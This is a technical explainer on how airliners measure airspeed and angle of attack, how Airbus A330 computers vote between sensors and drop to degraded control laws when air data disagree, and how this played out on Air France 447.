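# How airliners respond when air data disagree: autopilot disconnection, degraded control laws and lessons for learned systems

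## How does an airliner measure speed and angle of attack, and how do the measurements fail?

Air data are the quantities that an aircraft's instruments work out from the air flowing past it, chiefly airspeed, Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound), pressure altitude and angle of attack. Pilots use them to fly, and so do the computers that move a modern airliner's control surfaces. Any single sensor can fail, so airliners carry two or three of each kind. When the sensors disagree, the computers must pick a value, turn off the functions that need it, or hand control to the pilots, and each of these reactions has at some point gone badly wrong. Wrong air data started the events that led to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, the sudden pitch-down of Qantas flight 72 in 2008 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Engineers who put machine-learned components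 into safety-critical systems face a similar choice when an input looks unlike the training data.

Both the 2008 and 2009 cases involved the Airbus A330, a twin-engine long-haul jet. This section uses the A330 as its example because investigators have described its sensors in unusual detail.

### From pressure to airspeed

An airliner gets its airspeed from two pressures. Static pressure is the pressure of the surrounding air, which falls with height and therefore also gives altitude. Total pressure is what builds up in a pitot probe, a forward-facing tube that brings the oncoming air to a stop. It equals static pressure plus an extra amount due to the aircraft's motion. Below the speed of sound the two are related by

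total pressure / static pressure = (1 + 0.2 M²)^3.5

where M is the Mach number. At Mach 0.8 total pressure exceeds static pressure by about 52%, and at Mach 0.3 by only about 6%.

The same two pressures give calibrated airspeed, which is what pilots mean by "airspeed". It reflects how hard the air presses on the aircraft, and lift depends on that pressure. True airspeed, the actual speed through the air, is much higher than calibrated airspeed at high altitude because the air there is thin.

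The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012), the French accident investigation authority's report on Air France 447, describes how the A330 measures its speed. The aircraft has three pitot probes and six static pressure sensors. Converters turn the pressures into electrical signals for three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs). Each ADIRU contains an air data reference (ADR), which computes airspeed, Mach number and altitude, and an inertial reference, which senses acceleration and rotation and uses them to derive the aircraft's attitude and its speed over the ground.

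The captain's probe feeds ADR 1, the first officer's feeds ADR 2 and the standby probe feeds ADR 3. A standby instrument in the middle of the panel bypasses the ADRs, but it takes its pressure from the same probe as ADR 3, so it is not a fourth independent measurement. In normal operation the captain's display shows data from ADIRU 1 and the first officer's from ADIRU 2, and either pilot can switch to ADIRU 3 manually. All three units also feed the flight control computers. Engine management, the ground proximity warning and the transponder use the computed speeds too.

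### Angle of attack and the stall

The angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from pitch, which is the angle between the fuselage and the horizon. An aircraft that is sinking fast with its nose slightly up can have a very large angle of attack. Lift increases with the angle of attack up to a critical value. Beyond that value, the wing stalls, meaning that the flow over it becomes turbulent and lift falls rapidly. Pilots recover by lowering the nose to reduce the angle.

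Three vanes on the A330's forward fuselage, one on the left and two on the right, swing like weathervanes to line up with the airflow. Each sends its angle to its own ADIRU, which corrects it for the vane's mounting and for the position of the slats and flaps. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on Qantas 72, the angle of attack normally stays between 1 and 10 degrees, and is about 2 to 3 degrees in cruise. The A330, like most airliners, does not display it to the pilots.

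At Mach 0.8, by the BEA's figures, the margin between the normal cruise angle of attack and the angle that triggers the stall warning is only about 1.5 degrees. One degree corresponds to about 25 knots of airspeed in cruise, compared with 5 knots during take-off or approach. A vane that reads two degrees high has a small mechanical error, but that error exceeds the cruise margin.

The two kinds of measurement also depend on each other. A vane lines up reliably only when there is enough airflow. To prevent false warnings, the A330's logic therefore treats every angle of attack as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, and the stall warning stops working. The warning threshold also varies with Mach number, so a false Mach number can shift it.

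### Autopilot, control law and envelope protection

The crew selects a heading, an altitude or a route, and the autopilot calculates the manoeuvres needed to hold it. On the A330, the two computers that run the autopilot also run the autothrust, which controls engine power, and the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that shows the pilot which way to steer. When the autopilot disconnects, a pilot flies the aircraft with the sidestick.

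The flight control law still applies when that happens. Most of the A330's control surfaces have no mechanical link to the cockpit. Three primary computers (PRIMs, also called FCPCs) and two secondary ones use the control law to turn every command, whether from the pilot or the autopilot, into surface movements. In normal operation, pulling back on the stick commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to the aircraft's weight, and the computers find the elevator position that produces it.

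Envelope protection is a set of limits inside the control law. With the high-angle-of-attack protection working, the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The protection is designed to override the pilot, whereas a stall warning only alerts the pilot with a sound and a light. If the computers lose too much of the data they need, they switch to simpler laws that lack some or all of the protections, and the crew must then avoid a stall themselves. The autopilot can disconnect while every protection stays in place. But the autopilot and the protections both need air data, so one disturbance can remove them almost together, which is partly why accounts of these accidents confuse the two.

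### How ice crystals block a pitot probe

Every pitot probe on the A330 has an electric heater and drain holes, which normally keep it clear. The BEA describes how ice crystals can overwhelm them above about 30,000 feet. The crystals bounce off the aircraft's skin and the nose of the probe, so no ice builds up on the outside, but some enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drains can clear them, they form a partial plug, and the measured total pressure falls towards static pressure. Once the crystals thin out, the heater melts the plug and the reading recovers, usually within a minute or two. This can happen without any equipment fault. On Air France 447, the investigators found no malfunction in the computers that control the heating.

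The BEA calculated how such a plug would affect the readings of an A330-200 flying at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 into a 30-knot headwind. In its example, icing reduces the measured Mach number to 0.3. By the formula above, this drop corresponds to a loss of nearly nine-tenths of the extra pressure that comes from motion.

| Quantity | Real value | Indicated value |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
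| Calibrated airspeed | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Pressure altitude | 35,000 ft | about 34,700 ft |
| Outside air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Wind | 30 knots, headwind | 249 knots, tailwind |

Only the first two rows follow directly from the blocked tube. The rest are wrong because the ADR uses Mach number in its other calculations. The temperature probe still works, but it measures air that the aircraft's motion has compressed and warmed, and the ADR uses Mach number to calculate how much warming to subtract. At a false Mach 0.3 it subtracts too little, so the outside air appears 23 degrees warmer than it is. True airspeed, calculated from Mach number and temperature, comes out at 182 knots. The inertial reference finds the wind by comparing true airspeed with ground speed. Ground speed is still correct at 431 knots (461 minus the 30-knot headwind),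 so the calculated wind is an absurd 249-knot tailwind (431 minus 182).

The altitude error is smaller. On the A330-200, the static sensors read slightly high in cruise, and the correction for this depends on Mach number. When the Mach number is wrong, the indicated altitude drops by 300 to 350 feet on ADR 1 and ADR 2 but by only about 80 feet on ADR 3, because the correction also depends on where the sensors sit on the fuselage. The displayed vertical speed also jumps briefly. Identical ice in all three probes would therefore make the altitudes disagree, even though no static sensor had failed.

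### Detected failures and valid erroneous data

Each value that leaves an ADIRU carries a status label. Faults that the unit detects in itself or in a sensor circuit are easy to handle, because the unit can mark the affected value invalid and the receiving computers then ignore it.

In its review of the 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) distinguished angle-of-attack faults that the ADIRU detects from those it misses. If a wire in the sensor circuit breaks or shorts, the ADIRU detects the fault and stops marking the data valid. If a bird strike or a knock on the ground bends the vane, or a workshop miscalibrates the sensor, the circuit stays intact and the ADIRU sends a wrong angle that is still marked valid. The FAA calls this "valid erroneous" data.

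Self-testing can do little to detect these faults, because it checks the electronics, which are working correctly. On the A330, each vane has two independent electrical outputs, which the ADIRU compares. This exposes a fault in one output, but a bent vane shifts both equally. An iced pitot probe is similarly hard to detect, because the converter accurately measures the pressure in the tube after ice has made that pressure wrong.

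The remaining check is to compare one sensor with another. This comparison needs a tolerance because healthy vanes on opposite sides of the nose give different readings when, for instance, the aircraft slips sideways through the air. Boeing set the tolerance at 5.5 degrees in the revised 737 MAX software to allow for sensor inaccuracy and brief differences in airflow. Errors smaller than the tolerance go undetected. A tighter limit would catch more errors but also reject more healthy sensors.

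### The shapes a fault can take

A monitor usually acts on a discrepancy only after it has lasted for a set period, called the confirmation time, so how an error develops over time matters as much as its size.

The simplest shape is a step, a jump to a wrong value that then persists. A large step is the easiest fault to catch. A drift, or "runaway" in the ATSB's wording, grows steadily and so spends some time inside the tolerance, feeding small errors into the controls, before it crosses the limit. A spike can be over before the confirmation time runs out. It leaves almost no trace in later air data, because an ADR computes nearly every value afresh from the current measurement. (An inertial reference builds each value on the one before, so an error there carries forward.)

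An oscillating signal may never leave the tolerance if its swings are small. The FAA treated oscillation as a separate hazard on the 737 MAX, and Boeing added a filter to counter it. A frozen sensor keeps repeating an old value. This can be almost undetectable in cruise, because the true angle of attack stays close to 2 or 3 degrees and a vane stuck there agrees with the working vanes until the aircraft slows down or manoeuvres.

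Some faults also come and go. Engineers call these "soft" faults, and they are hard to reproduce in a workshop afterwards.

Comparing three sensors can fail when two go wrong together in a similar way, because the healthy third sensor is then the one that disagrees. The ATSB reports that Airbus had identified this possibility for angle of attack when it developed the A330, but considered the simultaneous failure of two ADRs "extremely improbable", a term with a defined meaning in aviation.

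### How unlikely a failure has to be

Certification rules limit how often a failure may happen according to its severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document for manufacturers, gives the current American scale. Its limits are averages per flight hour, and each applies to one "failure condition", such as the total loss of wheel braking.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
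|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable: about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote: about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| Hazardous | Crew overloaded, or a few people seriously or fatally injured | Extremely remote: about 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion |
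| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: about 1 in a billion or less |

The European guidance in force when the A330 was certified in 1993 set the same numerical limits. An extremely improbable failure is one that nobody expects to happen during the combined working lives of all aircraft of the type. The A330 and the related four-engine A340 had flown over 28 million hours by the time the ATSB reported. A failure with a rate of one per billion flight hours would have had roughly a 3% chance of happening at least once in that time.

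The limit of one in a billion per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one in 10 million for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance on the same rules, acknowledges that the hundred was arbitrary. The FAA keeps the number because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable, but it also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however rare. A calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

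Hidden faults make this kind of calculation harder because a second failure may occur long after the first. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since September 26, 2024, requires manufacturers seeking certification to limit the likelihood of a catastrophe from two failures when either could go unnoticed for more than one flight. A vane that freezes at its cruise angle could go unnoticed.

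Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion by test flying. Manufacturers have to estimate it largely by multiplying the rates of separate failures, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose each of three pitot probes independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking in a given hour. All three would then block in the same hour once in a billion hours. But if one cloud of ice crystals can block all three, which is called a common-cause failure, the true figure is closer to the chance of meeting such a cloud. In its guidance, the FAA therefore asks manufacturers to check that failures are independent by looking for shared errors in specification, design, installation and maintenance, and for environmental conditions that affect several channels at once.

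## How do Airbus computers choose between sensors, and what changes when they give up?

The A330's flight control computers use one set of rules when airspeed sensors fail one at a time and a separate check for pitot probes icing up together. The autopilot computers compare the same data using their own rules, so one cloud of ice crystals can set off several reactions. Some of the lost functions return automatically, while others can stay off for the rest of the flight.

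### Voting on airspeed

Each PRIM receives an airspeed from all three ADRs and reduces them to a single "voted" speed, which the control law uses. The BEA gives four rules:

1. With three valid speeds, the voted speed is the median, the middle value of the three.
2. If one speed deviates too much from the other two, the PRIMs reject it and use the average of the remaining two.
3. If the remaining two then differ too much, the PRIMs reject both and the control law changes to alternate 2.
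4. Separately, if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, the control law changes to alternate 2.

The median suits the first case because one wrong value cannot move it far, however large the error, whereas an average of three would shift by a third of the error. With two speeds left, there is no middle value, but averaging them still halves the error. The third rule is needed because comparing two conflicting sensors does not show which one is wrong.

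The BEA does not specify how many knots count as "too much". *ACARS MEssages Partially Decoded*, an internet forum post that tries to interpret the messages Air France 447 sent before the crash, gives a limit of 20 knots for the autopilot computers. The source is weak and the limit applies to a different set of computers, but the figure is adequate for an illustration. Suppose the true calibrated airspeed is 272 knots throughout and two probes ice up slowly, one after the other.

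| Situation | ADR 1 | ADR 2 | ADR 3 | Voted speed | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probes clear | 272 | 270 | 274 | 272 (median) | None |
| ADR 1 starts to fall | 255 | 270 | 274 | 270 (median) | None |
| ADR 1 falls further | 200 | 270 | 274 | 272 (average of two) | PRIMs reject ADR 1 |
| ADR 2 starts to fall | rejected | 256 | 274 | 265 (average of two) | None |
| ADR 2 falls further | rejected | 250 | 274 | none | PRIMs reject both, alternate 2 law |

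ADR 1's error reaches 72 knots, but the voted speed is never more than 7 knots from the true value. In the last row, the PRIMs stop selecting a speed even though ADR 3 has been right throughout, because they cannot identify the correct ADR from the speeds alone.

### When probes ice up together

Suppose that ADR 1 and ADR 2 drop in the same second, to 180 and 175 knots, while ADR 3 still reads 274. The median is 180, so the second rule would treat ADR 3 as the outlier, although it is the only correct one. The PRIMs would reject it and average the other two, giving 177.5 knots, about 95 knots too low. The third rule would not help, because the two false speeds differ by only 5 knots. Normal law would stay active with all its protections, despite the large airspeed error.

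The fourth rule catches this case, since the voted speed has fallen by 92 knots in a second. According to the BEA, this monitor exists specifically to detect the obstruction of several pitot probes. While all three ADRs are in use, one iced probe cannot trigger it, because the median hardly moves. (Once the PRIMs have rejected an ADR the voted speed is an average, and a sudden loss of just over 60 knots on one of the remaining two is enough.)

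The threshold is well above the rate at which an airliner's speed normally changes. At 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8, losing 30 knots of calibrated airspeed means losing about 46 knots of true airspeed. Slowing that much in one second would require a deceleration of nearly 2.5 g, far more than an airliner can produce in level flight. A gust can change airspeed without slowing the aircraft, but it would have to be extremely sharp to reach the threshold.

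Air France 447 triggered this monitor. The BEA published its first interim report in July 2009, almost two years before the flight recorders reached its laboratory. The report relied on 24 maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent by satellite during its last minutes. The format of one message showed that the flight control system still counted all three ADRs as valid when the monitor triggered. The voted speed was therefore the median of the three speeds, which can fall sharply only if at least two of them do. The recorders later confirmed that two speeds had fallen. The speed on ADR 2 began to fall between 2:10:03.5 and 2:10:05, and the speed on ADR 1 fell for less than a second just before 2:10:05.

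These rules can still miss a fault that affects two probes at once. If two probes clogged together but more slowly, so that the speed measured by each fell by 20 knots per second for five seconds, the voted speed would never fall fast enough to trigger the monitor. The two false speeds would also agree, so under these rules the PRIMs would reject the healthy ADR.

### When normal law comes back

A reversion triggered by the 30-knot monitor is provisional at first. According to the BEA's first interim report, the PRIMs use alternate 2 law for a set time and freeze the rudder travel limit, which normally restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed. At the end of this window, they compare the voted speed with its value at the start. If the two differ by less than 50 knots, normal law returns. Otherwise, alternate 2 law continues, the rudder limit stays frozen and the crew gets a message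 about it. The message comes ten seconds after the trigger, so the window evidently lasts about that long.

In the example above, suppose the voted speed was 272 knots when the window opened. This starting value has to be the speed before the drop, because otherwise a speed that fell and stayed low would pass the test. If ADR 1 has recovered to 268 knots when the window closes, the median of 268, 175 and 274 is 268. This is only 4 knots from the starting value, so normal law returns even though ADR 2 is still wrong. If both probes are still blocked, the voted speed is 92 knots from the starting value and the reversion stands.

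On Air France 447, the window would have closed at about 2:10:15. By then the speeds on ADR 1 (at about 2:10:08) and ADR 3 (at 2:10:14) had fallen again. The aircraft stayed in alternate law until it hit the sea.

Latching is the usual outcome. The BEA's second interim report examined thirteen earlier cases in which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed at high altitude. In twelve of them the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight, and in the other the change was temporary. The longest continuous period of invalid airspeed was three minutes and twenty seconds, so most of these crews flew without full protection long after their probes had cleared.

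The BEA does not explain why the system latches. A plausible reason is that ice comes and goes. In some of the thirteen cases the measured speed dropped in repeated spikes, and if normal law had returned after each one, the sidestick's effect on roll would have changed every time. Because of the latch, however, a fault lasting a minute can remove the stall protection for hours.

### The autopilot's own check

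The two autopilot computers validate the data themselves. Each compares every parameter from an ADR with the same parameter from the other two and marks it invalid if it deviates too much. It does the same for the three inertial references. An autopilot computer can function only if at least two ADRs and two inertial references pass its checks.

Losing one of the two computers has limited effects. If its autopilot was engaged, it disconnects with a red message and a cavalry-charge alarm. The other computer takes over the autothrust and supplies both pilots' flight directors. When both computers lose validity, the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors are all lost, and they do not all return in the same way.

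| Function | What happens when both computers are invalid | How it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Disconnects, red message and cavalry charge | A pilot presses the button, once the data are valid |
| Autothrust | Disconnects, amber message, thrust locks at its current value | A pilot presses the button, once the data are valid |
| Flight directors | Bars vanish and a red flag appears, but the function stays engaged | By themselves, about one second after the data become valid |

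Thrust lock prevents a sudden change of power when the autothrust disconnects. The engines keep the thrust they had, an amber "THR LK" flashes, and a chime sounds every five seconds until a pilot moves the thrust levers or presses the disconnect button on them. This works well if the thrust was right for level flight, but if the autothrust had just reduced power, the engines stay at low power until a pilot intervenes. In five of the thirteen earlier cases, the lock stayed on for more than a minute.

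The flight director bars behave differently because the computers never switch them off. The bars disappear while there is nothing valid to display, but the buttons on the panel stay lit. When two airspeeds agree again, the bars return without any action by the crew and are set to hold a heading and a vertical speed, whatever their previous setting. The BEA questioned whether they should reappear automatically, and its analysis of Air France 447 raised their effect on the pilots as an issue.

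That flight also shows how the separate checks can cause functions to be lost at different times. At 2:10:05, after the speeds on ADR 1 and ADR 2 had both fallen, one autopilot computer rejected the pair and the autopilot disconnected. The autothrust and the flight director bars kept working through the other computer for about three more seconds, until the speed on ADR 3 fell too.

Agreement between two speeds is also weak evidence that they are correct. In seven of the thirteen earlier cases the crew re-engaged an autopilot during the event. In two of those seven, they could do so because two speeds agreed, but both speeds were wrong. The BEA warned that an autopilot using falsely low speeds could move the control surfaces in ways unsuited to the aircraft's real speed. In two other cases the autothrust never disconnected, and the engines' fan speed, which indicates thrust, swung between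 48% and 100% of its reference value.

In October 2009, an A330 of the Australian airline Jetstar was at 39,000 feet when the captain's airspeed reading dropped momentarily from about 250 knots to 50 and the standby reading also dipped, FlightGlobal reported. The autopilot, autothrust and flight directors disconnected, and the flight controls went to alternate law. The crew followed the airline's procedure and re-engaged the autopilot and autothrust, but both soon disconnected again. According to Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database, the failure did not affect the flight path. The crew also saw the message NAV ADR DISAGREE, which means that the flight control system has rejected one ADR and then found a conflict between the other two, the situation covered by the third voting rule.

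### What each control law gives the pilot

The change of law matters for the rest of the flight because it alters both what the sidestick does and what keeps the aircraft within its safe limits.

| Law | Stick forward or back | Stick left or right | Protections that remain | Stall defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor | Rate of roll | Pitch and bank angle, load factor, high speed, high angle of attack | The computers hold the angle of attack below the stall |
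| Alternate 1 | Load factor | Rate of roll | Load factor and bank angle, sometimes reduced high- and low-speed functions | Stall warning |
| Alternate 2 | Load factor | Position of ailerons and spoilers | Load factor, sometimes reduced high- and low-speed functions | Stall warning |
| Direct | Position of elevators | Position of ailerons and spoilers | None | Stall warning |

The reduced speed functions gently push the nose towards a safer speed, but the pilot can override them. Besides these four, an abnormal attitudes law applies in extreme situations such as a bank angle above 125 degrees. It is a variant of alternate 2 with full roll authority and no automatic trim.

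The data that each law needs helps explain their order. Accelerometers in the inertial references measure load factor, so the computers can still control it without airspeed data. A fault in the air data therefore removes protections but leaves pitch control mostly unchanged. Direct law is for more serious failures, such as the loss of all three inertial references, when the computers can no longer control load factor.

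Airspeed still affects pitch control because a given elevator movement has more effect at higher speed, and normal law adjusts its commands to compensate. When the PRIMs have rejected all three ADRs, they use a variant called alternate 2B, which fixes some of these adjustments at values suited to the maximum speed (330 knots with flaps and slats retracted). The BEA found that this hardly changes the handling, although the response can feel unusual if the aircraft is abnormally slow. The high-speed values seem the cautious choice, since any error is likely to make the response sluggish rather than violent.

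Roll control changes more than pitch control. In normal law a centred stick commands zero roll rate, and the computers counter any disturbance. In alternate 2 a centred stick only centres the roll control surfaces, so the pilot has to correct each roll that turbulence starts. *AF447*, a forum post whose text appears to come from an Airbus manual, gives a maximum roll rate of 20 to 25 degrees per second in this law. In cruise the pilot therefore has to handle the two axes quite differently, actively correcting roll while the computers still largely stabilise pitch.

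On a conventional aircraft, the nose tends to drop as the speed falls, and the pilot has to pull harder and harder to stay level, which is a clue that a stall is getting close. The A330's load factor law removes this clue because the computers raise the nose by themselves to maintain lift. If thrust is too low to hold the speed, an A330 in alternate 2B will eventually stall even if nobody touches the stick. The certification authorities had accepted this lack of natural speed stability partly because envelope protection made it harmless. Alternate 2B removes that protection without restoring speed stability, and the BEA thought this could have contributed to the Air France pilot's failure to recognise the approaching stall.

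The cockpit does not make the differences between laws clear. The message for any alternate law reads "PROT LOST", although load factor protection always remains and other protections sometimes do. The only specific sign of alternate 2B is a small red "SPD LIM" flag beside the speed scale.

### A warning in place of a protection

In alternate and direct law, a stall warning replaces the angle-of-attack protection. A synthetic voice calls "STALL, STALL", followed by a cricket sound, and a warning light comes on. A separate flight warning computer produces the warning. It uses the highest valid angle of attack, whereas the PRIMs use the median airspeed, and it sets the warning threshold from the highest valid Mach number. Both choices make the warning sound earlier, since the wing stalls at a smaller angle at high Mach numbers. This is reasonable for a warning, because a false alarm usually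 does less harm than a missed stall. It would be a poor rule for a system that moves the elevators, because a single vane reading too high could then push the nose down.

Even so, the stall warning can fail along with the pitot probes. The angle of attack that triggers it is roughly constant below Mach 0.3, falls steadily up to about Mach 0.75, and drops faster from there to Mach 0.82. The highest Mach number is still correct if only one or two probes ice up, but if all three do, it reads too low and the threshold jumps. In the first seconds after the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the threshold probably rose to around 10 degrees, far above the measured angle of attack, and the warning stopped when it should have continued.

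In alternate law, a red and black strip on the speed scale normally marks the speed at which the stall warning will sound. The strip disappears once the PRIMs have rejected the ADRs, so the sound is then the only unambiguous warning. According to the manual text in *AF447*, alternate law also disables "alpha floor", a function that applies full thrust when the angle of attack gets too high.

Alternate law also makes the warning more common. The warning sounded in nine of the thirteen earlier cases, and the BEA could explain all nine by turbulence acting on an aircraft in alternate law at cruising Mach number, where the margin is small. A pilot's control input triggered the warning in only one of the nine.

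### Why remove a protection at all?

The crew loses stall protection just when it has lost reliable airspeed data. The argument for removing it is that a protection acting on false data can fly the aircraft into danger, and pulling on the stick may not stop it. The PRIMs process angle of attack with a separate algorithm, which let bad data through on Qantas 72. According to Australian Aviation's *ADIRUs still focus of investigation into Qantas A330 accident* (2009), false spikes from one ADIRU prompted the flight control system to command nose-down movements.

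A false airspeed can cause similar trouble, because high-speed protection raises the nose to slow the aircraft down. If a sensor fault made the speed read much too high, the protection would raise the nose of an aircraft that was already slow and push it towards a stall. If an iced pitot probe made the speed read too low, the protection would fail to act during a real overspeed. Once the PRIMs have rejected every speed reading, they cannot determine which error is present, so removing the protection at least has a predictable effect.

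The argument is weaker for angle of attack. The vanes that measure it still work when ice crystals block the pitot probes, and angle of attack is what matters for a stall. But an A330 that reverts to a degraded control law because its airspeeds disagree also loses its angle-of-attack protection. One difficulty is that the stall angle depends on Mach number, which is unreliable when the airspeeds are. A designer could use a cautious fixed limit instead, but the computers might then push the nose down when the aircraft is not close to a stall. Airbus left that judgement to the pilots, which is defensible only if they can be relied on to make it at short notice. Newer Airbus models can display a backup speed derived from other sensors, so the choice is less stark than when Airbus designed the A330.

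### How Boeing's modes differ

Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, including the 777 and 787, also have three control modes, each with less computer involvement than the last. In normal mode, the primary flight computers provide full control and envelope protection. Secondary mode resembles Airbus's alternate law. According to the aviation magazine Airways, the computers still calculate the surface commands in this mode, but the autopilot and most protections are unavailable. In direct mode, the pilots' controls command the surfaces without these calculations.

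The larger difference is in normal mode, where Boeing's limits are soft. If a 777 pilot tries to bank too steeply, the control wheel becomes much heavier, but the pilot can still exceed the limit by pushing hard enough. Boeing also kept the conventional speed stability that the A330 lacks, so the pilot can feel through the controls when the aircraft slows down. A pilot who suspects that a protection is acting on bad data can, in principle, overpower it without waiting for the computers to remove it, but a confused or frightened pilot can also overpower a protection that is working properly.

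Dropping to a simpler mode can also be risky on a Boeing, and problems other than bad air data can trigger it. In an airworthiness directive on the 777, the FAA (2004) reported that one of the three primary flight computers had reset itself during a test flight of a 777-300ER. Boeing then reproduced resets of one, two and all three computers in the laboratory. A triple reset forces the aircraft into direct mode, which disconnects the autopilot during an automatic landing. The FAA was concerned that an aircraft landing automatically in very low visibility could run off the runway if it lost automatic steering.

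## What happened after the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected?

Air France 447 hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after its autopilot disconnected. Ice corrupted the airspeed readings for only about the first minute, but by the end of that minute the aircraft was stalling, and it never recovered. The BEA reconstructed the sequence from the two flight recorders and the memories of the autopilot computers, which search teams raised from the seabed in 2011.

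### From cruise to stall in under a minute

The flight was travelling from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2:00 the captain left the cockpit to rest, as is routine on flights with three pilots. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying. He was 32 and had about 2,900 flying hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The copilot who took over the left-hand seat was 37 and had about 6,500 hours, nearly 4,500 of them on the type. The captain seems to have intended the less experienced copilot to be his deputy, but he never said so with both of them present.

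At about 2:08 the pilots turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid storm clouds shown on the weather radar, and reduced speed from Mach 0.82 to about 0.80. The autothrust slowed the aircraft by cutting engine fan speed to 84% of its reference value, below the roughly 95% needed for level flight. When the autothrust disconnected, the thrust lock held the engines at the lower setting for 13 seconds.

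| Time | Aircraft | Systems | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 ft, about 275 knots; a gust starts a roll to the right | Autopilot disconnects; alternate 2B law replaces normal law | Right-seat pilot takes control, pulls the stick back and to the left |
| 2:10:10 to 2:10:13 | Nose rising | Stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time; thrust locks | Little reaction |
| 2:10:16 | Pitch on its way to 11 degrees | Airspeed displays wrong | Left-seat pilot calls out the loss of the speeds, then alternate law |
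| 2:10:36 | About 37,000 ft, 223 knots, still climbing | Left-hand airspeed correct again | Left-seat pilot has asked for a descent; right-seat pilot lowers the nose a little |
| 2:10:51 | About 37,500 ft, AOA about 6 degrees | Continuous stall warning begins | Right-seat pilot selects full thrust and pulls back |
| About 2:11:06 | Close to its peak of 38,000 ft, 185 knots; pitch and AOA rise to 16 degrees | All three displayed airspeeds agree | Right-seat pilot keeps pulling back |
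| 2:11:42 | About 35,000 ft, AOA over 40 degrees, falling at 10,000 ft per minute | Airspeeds become invalid; stall warning stops | Captain returns |
| About 2:12:15 | Below 31,500 ft | Stall warning starts again | Right-seat pilot pushes forward |
| 2:14:28 | Hits the sea, pitch 16 degrees nose-up | Recordings end | |

The gust rolled the aircraft by 8.4 degrees in two seconds. The right-seat pilot countered with large stick movements, at times almost from one stop to the other, which kept the aircraft rocking from side to side. He had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, let alone with the direct roll control of alternate 2 law.

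The pilot flying pulled back on the stick, which made the aircraft climb. When the BEA simulated the first minute after the disconnection with nobody touching the stick, the aircraft gradually rolled further, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

The climb reached 7,000 feet per minute. Engines have little spare power at that height, so the aircraft gained altitude mostly by losing speed. By conservation of energy, the square of the speed falls by twice the height gained multiplied by the acceleration of gravity. An aircraft flying at a true airspeed of 461 knots that climbs 3,000 feet with no extra power from the engines slows to about 380 knots. As it slows, it needs a larger angle of attack to support its weight.

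For a few seconds the pilots nearly had the situation under control. The left-seat pilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The right-seat pilot let the nose come down, and by 2:10:49 pitch was just over 6 degrees and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees. But the aircraft was still climbing and losing speed. The left-seat pilot, who probably took the lower nose as a sign that his colleague was dealing with the problem, went back to looking for the fault. Two seconds later the stall warning started again, and the right-seat pilot raised the nose.

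The pilot flying may have first pulled back on the stick because of a false reading. As the probes iced up, his altimeter reading dropped by about 330 feet and the display showed a descent of some 600 feet per minute, so he may have been trying to return to his cruising altitude. That would not explain a climb of 3,000 feet. The BEA ruled out a badly adjusted seat and gives several possible reasons why he kept pulling, including his preoccupation with the roll and his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, but it does not choose between them.

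### How long were the airspeeds wrong?

The left-hand display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right-hand display for 61 at most. The right-hand display was wrong for longer because the left-seat pilot switched it from ADR 2 to ADR 3, a step that several procedures recommend for a faulty ADR. The probe feeding ADR 2 was about to clear, but the one feeding ADR 3 stayed blocked for roughly another 20 seconds.

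The aircraft entered the stall with a correct airspeed on the left-hand display, and all three displays were correct within about 15 seconds of the continuous stall warning. The displays did not show when any of them had become reliable again, and the control law did not change back.

The airspeed readings failed again at about 2:11:42, this time because of the stall rather than ice. By then the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees, and air that meets a forward-facing tube from so far below no longer builds up the full pressure inside it. To the pilots, it must have looked like the same fault had returned.

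### What the screens and alarms conveyed

The A330 lists faults, and often the actions to take, on a central screen called the ECAM (electronic centralised aircraft monitor). Airlines train their pilots to read it once they have the aircraft under control. During the first minute it showed many messages, including those for the loss of the autopilot, the loss of the autothrust and the change of control law. There was no message for the airspeed disagreement that had caused all of these, although the computers had detected it.

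The message screen has room for seven lines, and more urgent messages displace the others, so the list kept changing while the left-seat pilot tried to read it aloud. One line gave a maximum speed of 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but none gave a minimum. A pilot without a reliable airspeed reading could conclude that the main danger was flying too fast, and the usual response to that is to raise the nose and reduce thrust.

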